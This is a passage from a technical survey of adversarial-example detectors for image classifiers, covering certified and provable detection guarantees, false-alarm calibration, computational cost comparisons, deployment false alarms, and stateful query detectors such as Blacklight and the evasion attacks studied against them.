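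The certificate also replaces the impossible search in the reverse construction. The detector accepts an image only if its output is above 2.4 or below −2.4. An attack at 8/255 can move the output by 4.8, from 3 to −1.8. This makes the label wrong, but the certificate fails, so the detector rejects the image. The same rule rejects a clean image of a cat with an output of 2.

For real networks, which have many layers, the bounds that a certificate computes are usually too conservative. The certificate may therefore fail on an image whose label no attack could change, so the detector rejects more images than the theorem requires.

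Tramèr compares a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both on CIFAR-10. The classifier had 39% certified robust accuracy at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%. These results roughly match the factor of two in the theorem, although two pairs are weak evidence. Certified accuracy is also less informative about plausibility, because with unlimited computation anyone could certify an existing robust classifier by checking every nearby image.

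No detector-aware attack within the stated budget can lower these figures, which is a major advantage over the experimental results. But a system that succeeds on 37% of images is of little use for most purposes.

### The prime-number detector

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first guarantees for when detection must succeed. The exact conditions matter because a guarantee covering every change within 8/255 would let Tramèr's construction turn the detector into a provably robust classifier at 4/255.

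The detector describes each image by its embedding from the classifier and by a copy of the image with each pixel value rounded to a prime number. For instance, the method multiplies a value of 0.38 by 100, rounds the result down to 37 or up to 41 depending on a secret bit for that pixel, and divides by 100. A value of 0.385 gives the same result, so the rounding removes some small changes.

For each description, the detector finds the $K$ stored clean images closest to the incoming one. It then compares the two groups of neighbours using the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance, which matches the members of one group with those of the other and measures how much the distances within one group differ from those within the other. With three neighbours per group, the GW distance is zero if they are 1, 1 and 2 apart in both groups, and large if they are 1, 1 and 2 apart in one group and 3, 3 and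 6 apart in the other.

The main theorem states that, with high probability,

$$|\text{GW}^2_{\text{adv}} - \text{GW}^2_{\text{clean}}| \ge \tau, \qquad \tau = \max\{L_{\text{adv}} - U_{\text{clean}},\; L_{\text{clean}} - U_{\text{adv}},\; 0\}.$$

$L$ and $U$ are lower and upper limits on the squared GW distance for clean and attacked images. If the two ranges overlap, $\tau$ is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the difference is at least zero. Another result limits the detector's errors, but only when $\tau$ is positive.

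That is difficult to achieve. With ten neighbours split evenly into a near half and a far half, $L_{\text{adv}}$ exceeds $U_{\text{clean}}$ only if

$$\gamma - D > 2.7\,(R_1 + R_2).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the gap between the two halves, measured from the attacked image in the embedding, and $D$ is the width of that image's neighbourhood in the prime-number description. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the limits on the radii of the clean neighbourhoods. Kaul and colleagues report a gap of 3.567 in an example. Even if $D$ were zero, that gap would be enough with this split only if $R_1 + R_2$ were below about 1.3.

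The supporting theorems that limit the size of attacked neighbourhoods have a more basic problem. They require the attacked image to keep the same nearest neighbours as the original, but the GW distance depends only on the distances among the neighbours, not their distances to the incoming image. If the neighbours stay the same in both descriptions, the GW distance doesn't change. An attack can change it only by changing at least one group of neighbours. A real attack may well do that, but the theorems don't cover that case.

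The proofs also assume that the average squared movement of an image's features is at most $d\sigma^2\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is a constant. A limit on the average offers little protection because an attacker looks for unusually effective changes. An upper limit on movement also doesn't imply that an attack must move the features far, although the paper states that the leading term of $\tau$ grows with $\epsilon^2$.

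The detector in the experiments differs from the one in the theorems. It gives six numbers to a support vector machine, a type of trained classifier, three of which describe global neighbourhoods, which the theorems don't cover. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.8% for PGD and 97.0% for a pixel-flip attack based on the one-pixel method. With local features alone, accuracy on four attacks ranged from about 63% to 76%. If the theorem's conditions usually held with a positive $\tau$, the local comparison should have done much better.

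Detector-aware attacks reduced the full detector's accuracy to 84–90%, but the attacker didn't know the secret bits. The detector may be useful, but Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are local and depend on explicit assumptions. This claim is much narrower than saying that adversarial changes are always detectable.

The theorems about RLT are also conditional. One proves that RLT flags an attacked image if either of the image's two normalised scores is so far from typical that the score's square alone exceeds the threshold. This condition is almost the definition of being flagged. Yun and colleagues present these results as sufficient conditions and state that RLT is not a certified defence.

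The paper also proves that a system's overall accuracy is at least its clean accuracy multiplied by its robust accuracy, whatever the share of attacks. For FGSM at 5% FPR, that is 88.53% × 91.54% = 81.04%. This bound is loose, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies and so can't be lower than the smaller one, here 88.53%. The choice of bound affects the recommended threshold. The product is highest at 10% FPR, while the smaller of the two accuracies is highest at 5% among the settings listed. Neither bound guarantees accuracy against other attacks, because the 91.54% was measured on FGSM.

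### Guarantees about false alarms

Limiting false alarms is much easier, because no attacker chooses the clean images. A short proof shows that the sorting rule from the first section keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below the target. Suppose an operator has scores from $n$ clean calibration images and the next clean image comes from the same source. If all $n+1$ scores are different, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 calibration images and a target FPR of 5%, the rule sets the threshold at the highest calibration score. The new score exceeds it only if it ranks first out of 20, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only reduce this probability.

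The same arithmetic gives the smallest usable calibration set. A 5% target requires at least 19 images, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. With fewer images, the rule sets an infinite threshold and the detector never flags anything.

The operator must finish building the detector before scoring the calibration images. If RLT's reconstruction networks were trained on those images, they would probably reconstruct them unusually well, making the scores and the threshold too low for new images. Yun and colleagues therefore used 40,000 images to train the networks, 5,000 to put the two scores on a common scale, 5,000 to set the threshold, and another 5,000 to test it.

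The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an individual threshold can produce a higher FPR. In 100 trials with 100 calibration images each, the FPR averaged 5.25%, but the 95th percentile was 8.32%. With 2,500 images, the 95th percentile was 5.76%. The guarantee also no longer holds if future clean images stop resembling the calibration images.

USAD's permutation test limits false alarms on batches by the same ranking argument, with random divisions of the pool in place of calibration images.

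Neither guarantee covers how well the detector catches attacks. A detector that ignored the image and used a random number as its score would meet the 5% guarantee exactly, but it would catch only 5% of adversarial images.

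## Measurements of computation, memory and running time

A detector requires computation to fit it, to calibrate its threshold and to run it on every image, and it also takes up memory. In papers, "lightweight" usually refers to only one or two of these requirements. RLT, which looks for disagreement between a classifier's layers, stores few extra weights but has to run the classifier at least once more on every image.

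### Costs before the first image

Yun and colleagues train RLT's added networks for 50 passes over 40,000 clean images, a total of 2 million image presentations. Training doesn't require generating adversarial images, which can be the most compute-intensive step in preparing a detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far estimate that training their response-profile detector for vision-language models takes four forward passes (runs of the image encoder on one image) per training image, plus a little computation for the small network that makes the final decision. Their formula excludes generating the adversarial images. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes. The 20 steps they use on CIFAR-10 therefore take the equivalent of about 60 forward passes per attacked image, and their 200-step Carlini-Wagner attack takes about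 600.

Scoring 5,000 clean images to calibrate this detector takes about two and a half minutes on a fast graphics card, at 29 milliseconds per image. Collecting a representative set of that size probably takes much longer. The operator has to repeat the calibration whenever the classifier, the preprocessing or the source of the images changes.

### Operations, throughput and delay

Researchers measure a detector's computation and speed in three ways. The operation count is the number of arithmetic operations per image, throughput is the number of images the system processes per second when it handles many together, and delay is the time it takes to return a result for a single image.

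These can rank two detectors differently, because a graphics card does thousands of calculations at once and a single small image leaves most of it idle. Suppose detector A runs the classifier on four altered copies of an image side by side, while detector B does a long chain of small calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before. With invented figures:

| Detector | Operations | Delay for one image | Time per image in a batch of 128 |
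|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 passes | 6 ms | 2.0 ms |
| B | 0.1 pass | 10 ms | 0.13 ms |

B does a fortieth of the arithmetic that A does and is about 15 times faster in large batches, but A is faster on a single image. A would therefore be better for a robot that has to react to each camera frame, and B for a website that checks millions of uploaded photographs.

KoALA, which flags an image when two rules for choosing a label disagree, shows how little an operation count can reveal about time. Each rule compares the image's embedding with one prototype per class. ResNet-18 embeddings normally have 512 numbers, so with ten classes the two rules make about 10,000 comparisons per image, while the classifier itself does at least tens of millions of operations. Li and Shoukry nonetheless measured a noticeable slowdown on batches of 128 images:

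| Network | Without KoALA | With KoALA | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.27 s | 0.32 s | 19% |
| CLIP | 1.03 s | 1.09 s | 6% |

The added time is about 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds per image for both models, and CLIP's percentage is lower mainly because CLIP itself is slower. Much of the added time may go into starting many small calculations and moving data between them. Since the times are rounded to a hundredth of a second, the true overheads could be from 15% to 23% for ResNet-18 and from 5% to 7% for CLIP. These figures measure throughput, so they don't show how long KoALA would delay a single image.

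Vashagh and Razavi-Far did measure single-image delay, on an A100, a graphics card for data centres. The clock covered the image encoder, the detector's features and the verdict, but not the loading of the image. On CIFAR-10, the delays were:

| Detector | Encoder passes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 | 5.88 ms |
| Distance to nearest clean neighbours | 1 | 6.01 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 6.12 ms |
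| Response profile, original image only | 1 | 12.83 ms |
| Response profile, original and three altered copies | 4 | 29.27 ms |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far write that encoder passes take up most of the running time in practice. That is roughly right for the full detector, whose three altered copies of the image add 16.4 milliseconds, or about 5.5 each. But the version that uses only the original image takes more than twice as long as the simplest detector, with the same number of encoder passes. Computing its features seems to take about 7 milliseconds, longer than the encoder takes, even though they involve only 70 text similarities and a small graph. Better code might remove much of this delay without changing the method. Running all four versions of the image through the encoder together might also shorten the total running time, although it wouldn't reduce the arithmetic.

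The prime-number detector of Kaul and colleagues also runs a chain of small steps. For each image, it makes four comparisons with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. No known method computes this distance both exactly and quickly for large groups of neighbours, so the detector approximates it. The detector also searches stored clean images for the image's nearest neighbours. If an operator stored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a direct search through the 3,072 pixel values of each would take about 154 million squared differences, more than half the number of multiplications in a ResNet-110 pass. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation than simpler detectors and recommend it where assurance matters more than keeping the delay very short.

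USAD, the batch test by Zhou and colleagues, has to wait for a batch of images to arrive, and a faster processor can't shorten that wait. At ten images per second, the first image in a batch of 50 waits about five seconds before the test can start. The arithmetic is modest by comparison, since 50 reference images and 50 new ones form 4,950 pairs, and the random reshuffles can reuse their similarities. However, the noise comparison needs at least one more pass for each incoming image.

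These times should not be ranked together. Zuo and colleagues' few-pixel detector took about half a millisecond per CIFAR-10 image and the response-profile detector took 29 milliseconds, but the two experiments used different hardware, software and networks. Dividing each time by the classifier's time on the same machine helps a little, but KoALA's ratio would be three times as high on ResNet-18 as on CLIP, although it adds about the same number of milliseconds to both.

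### Four detectors on the same classifier

A fair ranking needs the same classifier, images and way of counting. Yun and colleagues provide one for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110. They compare RLT with three other methods: LNG, which places an image in a graph of reference images, BEYOND, which uses a second encoder, and a 2021 defence by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues that also depends on an external pre-trained network. The AUCs are for fixed attacks that the detectors did not see in training:

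| Detector | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) | AUC, FGSM | AUC, AutoAttack | AUC, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | 5.25 | 38.12 | 95.33% | 81.95% | 85.76% |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 | 98.51% | 58.47% | 94.71% |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 98.89% | 99.16% | 99.27% |
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 | 99.85% | 99.99% | 95.95% |

RLT and BEYOND both need far fewer operations and parameters than Mao's method, and both have higher AUCs on every attack in the table. Their AUCs were also higher on PGD, at 99.28% for BEYOND and, in a separate experiment, 99.47% for RLT, compared with 82.61% for Mao's method.

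RLT is a better choice than LNG when memory is scarce, because it has less than a third of the parameters and higher AUCs. But LNG needs 42% fewer operations. An operator who cares only about computation would lose little detection performance by using LNG against FGSM or Square, but against AutoAttack LNG is close to guessing.

BEYOND uses more resources than RLT by both measures, but its AUC on Square is three points higher, so RLT isn't better in every respect. BEYOND may also do better on AutoAttack, where RLT's 99.99% is in doubt.

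The comparison doesn't specify whether it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation or two, or whether its totals include the classifier's own pass. Adding up the layers of a standard ResNet-110 gives about 253 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, which is 0.25 billion operations under the first convention and 0.51 billion under the second. RLT's 0.491 billion could therefore cover the original image plus one altered copy under the first convention, or the altered copy alone under the second.

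Whether the totals include the classifier pass matters most for LNG. If they include a pass of 0.253 billion operations, LNG adds 0.033 billion and RLT adds 0.238 billion, about seven times as many. If the totals cover only the detectors, RLT needs 1.7 times as many operations as LNG. RLT needs more in both cases, but an operator deciding whether it is worth the extra computation would want to know which ratio is right.

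The number of parameters doesn't track the number of operations, because networks reuse some weights far more than others. ResNet-110 has 1.73 million parameters and applies each one about 146 times per image, as it slides the same small filters over the picture. The networks that reconstruct RLT's inner layers use each weight about once, so even 2.59 million weights would add only about 1% to the multiplications in a classifier pass. Nearly all of RLT's extra computation must come from running altered copies through the classifier, so the number of copies affects computation much more than the size of the added networks does. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, one copy did almost as well as four, with an average AUC 0.01 points lower.

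### Storage

At four bytes per parameter, RLT takes up about 10 megabytes, BEYOND 82 and Mao's method 152. These differences hardly matter in a data centre but could matter on a small device.

Yun and colleagues also express storage as a multiple of the classifier's size, so the result depends on which classifier is used. BYOL, a self-supervised encoder of the kind BEYOND needs, has 25.6 million parameters, which is 31 times the size of their MobileNet classifier but only 3.2 times the size of their RepVGG classifier. On a vision transformer, RLT's own networks had 0.337 times the classifier's parameters. A vision transformer of this type normally has about 86 million parameters, so RLT's networks would have about 29 million, slightly more than the BYOL encoder. RLT therefore seems to need less storage than BEYOND only when the classifier is small.

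RLT can shrink, though. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with PGD at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), Yun and colleagues varied the size of the reconstruction networks:

| Classifier | Detector parameters | Multiple of classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5,160,992 | 2.98 | 99.84% |
| ResNet-110 | 416,608 | 0.24 | 99.57% |
| ResNet-110 | 73,588 | 0.04 | 99.63% |
| MobileNet | 1,540,744 | 1.89 | 97.37% |
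| MobileNet | 394,984 | 0.48 | 96.07% |
| MobileNet | 60,804 | 0.07 | 87.66% |

Shrinking the detector 70-fold reduced the AUC by only 0.2 points on ResNet-110, but a 25-fold cut reduced it by almost ten on MobileNet. The larger loss matters because a small detector would be most useful on phones and robots that run MobileNet. In a different experiment on CIFAR-10, reducing the reconstruction networks from five layers to two raised the AUC of RLT's inner-layer test by 11 points on Square but lowered it by two on PGD.

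Parameter counts also leave out working memory. A classifier can normally discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but RLT has to keep them until the last layer has run, because it reconstructs from that layer's activations. In ResNet-110, keeping the full output of all 54 residual blocks takes about 516,000 numbers per image, or 2 megabytes. For a batch of 128 images, that is about 264 megabytes, far more than the detector's own weights. An implementation that shortens the activations first would need less.

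Detectors that compare an image with stored examples need more memory as the collection grows. At 1,024 numbers per example, 40,000 examples take up 41 million numbers. Some of these detectors also store a graph of which examples are neighbours. Yun and colleagues assume the graph has one entry for every possible pair, so it alone takes 1.6 billion numbers, and the total is 948 times the size of ResNet-110. This assumption is pessimistic, because the graph could be stored as a list of each example's neighbours, which would need only 800,000 entries if each example had 20.

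*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of stored prototypes that a detector compares with an image's activations. The detectors it builds on use many prototypes, and the number depends on the training data. FADER replaces these comparisons with a network in which the designer sets a fixed number of prototypes. It used up to 73 times fewer prototypes on MNIST and up to 50 times fewer on CIFAR-10, without losing accuracy on clean or adversarial images.

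A 50-fold reduction in prototypes speeds up only the comparisons, because the classifier still has to compute the activations. If the comparisons took 10% of the total time, cutting them 50-fold would save 9.8% of it. The saving would be much larger for a small classifier with a huge collection of prototypes.

### A cheap test in front of an expensive one

Tests that use only the pixels need even less computation. A simple version of Corbino's gradient-energy ratio needs about 13 operations per pixel on a colour image: five to convert the pixel to grey, three each for the horizontal and vertical differences (subtract, square, add), and two to add up the squared pixel values. A 227 × 227 image has 51,529 pixels, so the total is about 670,000 operations. More accurate gradient estimates would need perhaps two or three times as many.

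A ResNet-50 pass on an image of about this size takes roughly 8 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. The pixel test takes about 1/12,000 as many, and closer to 1/1,000 as many as a pass of a compact classifier such as SqueezeNet. Reading and decoding the image file may take longer than the test itself, so the test won't be 12,000 times faster in practice.

An operator could use such a test to decide which images deserve an expensive one. Suppose the cheap test costs 0.01 of a classifier pass and sends the most suspicious 10% of images to a detector that costs 3 passes. The average cost is

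$$0.01 + 0.10 \times 3 = 0.31 \text{ passes per image},$$

instead of 3 passes for running the expensive detector on everything. With the classifier's own pass included, the total falls from 4 passes to 1.31.

Running the slow detector only on images that the fast test flags saves computation but limits detection, because the slow detector never sees the adversarial images that the fast test misses. If the fast test forwards 90% of adversarial images, the pair can't catch more than 90%, and if the slow detector catches 95% of those forwarded, the pair catches 85.5%. False alarms also fall, since the system rejects an image only when both tests flag it. If the fast test forwarded 10% of clean images and the slow detector flagged 5% of those, the overall false-positive rate would be about 0.5%. The real rate would probably be higher, because the fast test tends to forward the strangest clean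 images.

The average of 0.31 passes per image also assumes that attacks are rare. If half of the incoming images were adversarial, the fast test would forward 90% of those and about 10% of the clean ones, or half of all images. The average would rise to 1.51 passes, almost five times as many. An attacker who wanted to slow the system down wouldn't need to fool the classifier, because photographs of gravel or printed text might be enough to trigger a test of jaggedness.

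If an attacker who knows about the detector finds a smooth perturbation that fools the classifier, the attacked image can clear the lightweight gradient-energy test and never reach the stronger detector. Sending a random 5% of the images that clear this test to the stronger detector would add 0.135 passes per image on average (5% of 90%, times 3). It would catch a few of these attacks, which might be enough to alert the operator that some are getting through.

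### Paying at training or at use

Adversarial training puts nearly all of its cost before the first image. The resulting classifier needs the same single pass as an ordinary one, provided that the architecture stays the same. (Many of the most robust classifiers are larger, so they do cost more per image.)

By a rough calculation, a detector that runs one extra forward pass per image adds more computation than adversarial training with ten-step PGD only after about 150 million images. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs processes 5 million images, and PGD adds ten forward and backward passes to each, which take about as much computation as 30 forward passes. The detector would process 150 million images in almost five years at one image per second, or in about 17 days at 100 per second.

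Fitting RLT barely changes this comparison, since it takes about 8 million passes, or about four for each of its 2 million image presentations. On computation alone, a detector suits a system that handles few images or changes its classifier often, and adversarial training suits one that handles many images and rarely changes its classifier. An operation count also doesn't measure how much each method reduces clean accuracy.

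### What the computation buys

Comparing how much AUC each additional pass adds is more useful than dividing AUC by operations. The ratio would be a poor measure of value because guessing has an AUC of 50% and requires no operations.

RLT's inner-layer test adds very little computation because it uses activations that the classifier has already computed. RLT's other test needs another pass for the altered copy. On CIFAR-10, that pass did not help on FGSM, but it raised the AUC on Square by more than ten points and roughly doubled robust accuracy against Orthogonal-PGD, a detector-aware attack. Testing only on FGSM would therefore have missed the benefit of the part of RLT that helps most against an informed attacker.

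The three altered copies also improved the response-profile detector. A version using only the 40 of its 43 numbers that don't need the copies caught 86.55% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, while the full version caught 92.85%. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, using the copies would catch one additional attack in about 16,000 images. At 16.4 milliseconds per image, that is more than four minutes of A100 time for each additional attack. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed attack could do. It would be worthwhile for a door controlled by face recognition, but probably not for a site that sorts holiday photographs.

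When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector directly, the full version had an average AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 over three attacks, while detectors that used nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance had about 69%. The response profile raised the AUC by about ten points, but its delay was nearly five times as long. An AUC of 79% is still too low for a system that can tolerate few false alarms.

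More computation does not always give more robustness. BEYOND needs 46% more operations than RLT but has less than half of its robust accuracy against Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255. BEYOND is ahead only at the smaller budget of 0.01, by 13 points. Replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one raised RLT's robust accuracy by about 70 points under a different detector-aware attack, and this adds no operations per image if the architecture is unchanged. LNG needs the fewest operations of the four methods in the table, but it has no detector-aware result in the same comparison, so its low operation count can't be weighed against its robustness.

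## False alarms and repeated queries in running systems

Every alarm rejects an image or takes up someone's time, and most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of the 99,900 clean images), so only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are true.

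### How low the false-positive rate has to be

If a share $p$ of the images is adversarial, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

In the example, half of the alarms are correct when the FPR is about 0.1%, because the detector then raises 95 true alarms and 95 false ones among the 99,900 clean images. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%.

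Most detection rates in the earlier sections are for an FPR of 5% or 10%. The strictest common setting, 1%, is still ten times too high for this example. Zuo and colleagues' few-pixel detector had an FPR of 0.0% against one attack, but they tested it on only 1,000 clean images. A detector with a true FPR of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on a set that small. Showing that an FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

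A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. With the TPR Yun and colleagues measured on FGSM at 1% FPR, RLT would raise about 58 true alarms and 999 false ones in the example, so 5.5% of its alarms would be true.

The same experiment helps determine when a detector is worth running. Without RLT, the classifier labels 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of FGSM images correctly. With RLT at 1% FPR, the system succeeds on 91.77% of clean images and 71.43% of FGSM images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, overall accuracy is 92.42% without the detector and 91.75% with it. RLT raises overall accuracy only when more than about 1.6% of the images are adversarial.

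Overall accuracy counts refusing a clean image and missing a successful attack as equally bad, which few operators would accept. At one attack per 1,000 images, running RLT at 1% FPR is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least 16 times as much harm as refusing a clean image. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 160 times as much harm. Yun and colleagues recommend 1%, the lowest FPR they list, when at most 1% of images are adversarial, but their rule doesn't include the option of running no detector.

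Kantaros and colleagues set VisionGuard's threshold with a rule that gives equal weight to the rates of false alarms and missed attacks, although in the example one percentage point of FPR is 999 images and one point of TPR is a single image.

False alarms are a bigger problem in video. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so an FPR of 5% means 5,400 false alarms an hour, and even 0.1% means 108. They would probably come in long bursts because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

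### New cameras, compression and lighting

A threshold depends on the clean images the operator used to set it. A new camera may have a noisier sensor, stronger compression may add block edges, and poor light may make the camera amplify noise along with the signal. Any of these can raise the scores of clean images.

On new clean images from the same source, RLT's FPR stayed close to its 5% target, at 5.58%. Yun and colleagues then altered the clean images in five ways. They first kept the old threshold and then set a new one on images altered in the same way:

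| Change to clean images | FPR, old threshold | FPR, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Pixelation gives every pixel in a small block the same value. With the old threshold, it would cause about 78,700 false alarms in the stream of 100,000 images.

The table doesn't show how many attacks RLT still catches after recalibration. If four-fifths of pixelated clean images score above the old threshold, the new one must be much higher, and some adversarial images may fall below it. An operator would also have to measure the TPR again.

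A strict threshold doesn't protect against this problem. In another test, Yun and colleagues added random noise of up to 32/255 and kept only images whose label didn't change. The FPR rose from 5% to 17.51% at one threshold and from 1% to 12.38% at a stricter one. The stricter threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms on ordinary images but less than a third on noisy ones. Noise of up to 8/255 had hardly any effect at either threshold.

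Calibrating the threshold on a mixture of conditions can help. In a related analysis, a threshold set on only one kind of harmless change flagged too many images with other changes. Calibrating on crops, flips and noise together brought the FPR for those three back to about 5%. However, a combined threshold controls only the average FPR. If half of the images came from a daytime camera with an FPR of 1% and half from a night-time camera with an FPR of 9%, the average would be 5%, but 90% of the false alarms would come from the night-time camera.

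An operator who sees the alarm rate jump from 5% to 35% can't tell from the rate alone whether a camera has changed or an attack has begun. Recalibrating automatically on recent images is risky, because many adversarial images could raise the threshold enough for later ones to pass. It is safer to recalibrate on images the operator has taken with the new equipment.

Batch tests have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tried the two parts of USAD on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. With 50 images per batch and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the noise test flagged 7.77% of the harmless batches and the feature-spread test flagged 9.75%. Both tests flagged every batch of PGD images at 4/255.

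When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, the two tests still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the PGD batches. This suggests that an operator who has examples of a mild shift beforehand can allow for it with little loss of detection. The result is weaker evidence for streams where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 5% of batches of 50 contain any adversarial image, and nearly all of those contain just one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD needs much larger batches when attacks are this sparse.

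### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the image. This works if the user has another way to get in, such as using a key or asking a member of staff. A robot or a car still has to act after it rejects a frame. If it always stops, an attacker can disable it by triggering the detector, without fooling the classifier.

The system can also send flagged images to a human reviewer. The reviewer usually can't see the perturbation but can check whether the label is right, for example by noticing that a pepper has been labeled a doormat. At 30 seconds per image, reviewing the 5,090 alarms in the example would take about 42 hours. A reviewer who finds an error in only one of every 54 alarms may also stop looking carefully.

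A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it also has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both tests would flag about 90 adversarial and 250 clean images, so 27% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If the second test instead flagged half of the clean images that the first had flagged, because both react to gravel or printed text, only 3.5% would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the second test could flag at most about 1.8% of the clean images that the first had flagged.

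Taking another photograph is a weak second test if the camera and scene stay the same, because whatever caused the first false alarm is probably still there. It helps more when the attacker altered a stored file and can't alter the new photograph. If the attacker controls the connection between the camera and the classifier, the second image can be adversarial too.

Each response also gives the attacker some information. An attacker whose image is rejected can change it slightly and try again, but the defender can look for these repeated attempts.

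### Detectors that remember past images

An attacker who sees only a classifier's answers usually has to submit many versions of the same image. The one-pixel attack, for example, needed more than 10,000 queries per image. Stateful detectors keep a history of queries and look for these near-identical submissions. An early stateful detector from 2020 compared images only within each user account, so an attacker could avoid it by spreading the queries over several accounts.

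*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that compares each image with earlier queries from everyone. It works roughly as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the rounded values and convert the contents of each position to a hash, a short code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.
3. Keep a selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
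4. Count how many of them match the fingerprint of an earlier image, and raise an alarm if there are enough matches.

With a rounding step of 50, the values 120, 130, 60 and 210 become 2, 2, 1 and 4. A near-copy with values of 123, 128, 61 and 214 gives the same four numbers and therefore the same hash. Looking up a hash takes about the same time on average however many images are stored.

Fingerprints should work particularly well against few-pixel attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows of 20 consecutive values, and changing one pixel affects at most 22 of them if its three colour values are adjacent. Two queries from a one-pixel search would therefore share nearly all their hashes, even if the changed pixel is far brighter in one than in the other.

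Fingerprints also match when nobody is attacking. A fixed security camera sends thousands of similar frames, and a shop may photograph every product against the same background. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to distinguish attacks from harmless queries by looking at the order of the classifier's outputs. An attacker uses each output to choose the next image, so the probability of the original label tends to change gradually. The researchers expect the probabilities for ordinary camera frames to vary without this pattern.

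Their method first finds similar images using randomly chosen windows. A secret random offset in the rounding makes it harder for an attacker to predict which changes will alter a window. Once a group contains at least 15 images, the method takes the classifier's probabilities for the first image's label, in order of arrival, and applies the Ljung-Box test:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

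Here $n$ is the number of images and $r_k$ is the correlation between each probability and the one $k$ images earlier. If the probability falls by the same amount at each of 15 queries, $r_1$ is 0.8, and with $h = 1$, $Q$ is 11.7. Unrelated probabilities would produce a value at least that high less than once in 1,000 times. If $r_1$ is 0.2, $Q$ is 0.7, and unrelated probabilities would produce a value at least that high about 39% of the time. The method raises an alarm when this chance is below 2.5%.

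Lee and colleagues compared their method with Blacklight on sequences of 50 images, using 100 sequences of each kind. The attacks included Square and four others that need only the classifier's answers. The table gives the number of sequences flagged on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

| Sequence | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
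| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its usual settings, Blacklight would be useless for a fixed camera, and tuning it to avoid those false alarms makes it miss about half of the attacks. The new method avoids both problems here. It raised no false alarms in 300 harmless sequences, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Real scenes can also change gradually, for instance at dusk or when a van drives slowly past, and the probabilities might look like those from an attack.

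The paper's main comparison, an FPR of 0.06 against 0.42 for Blacklight on ImageNet, is harder to interpret. The paper defines this FPR as the share of flagged images that are harmless, and the TPR as the share that belong to an attack. The two rates would then have to add up to 1, but the reported values don't.

The method detected attacks after an average of 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, two of the attacks needed roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries to succeed, so a system could stop them long before that point.

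### Evasion, storage and privacy

An attacker who knows how the fingerprints work can try to keep them from matching. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by raising or lowering one value in every window by one rounding step, which changes every hash but leaves most of the picture unchanged. Another attack, OARS, first learns how much noise it needs to avoid detection. On 20 ImageNet images, it succeeded against Blacklight 35% or 55% of the time, depending on the underlying attack. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first stage of the new method.

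They didn't test an attack aimed at the second stage. An attacker could disguise the gradual change in the probabilities by sending some queries in random order or adding extra copies of the picture. This would take more queries, but the attacker may be able to send them if the system doesn't block similar images until the second stage confirms an attack.

The method needed little storage in the experiments, at most 7.5 megabytes for the windows and 17.9 megabytes for the saved probabilities on ImageNet. The windows are stored in Bloom filters, compact tables used to check whether an item has probably appeared before. Each filter has a maximum size of 100,000, and each ImageNet image contributes 75 windows. If the maximum refers to windows, one filter covers only about 1,300 images. An attacker could wait until a busy website had replaced the relevant entries.

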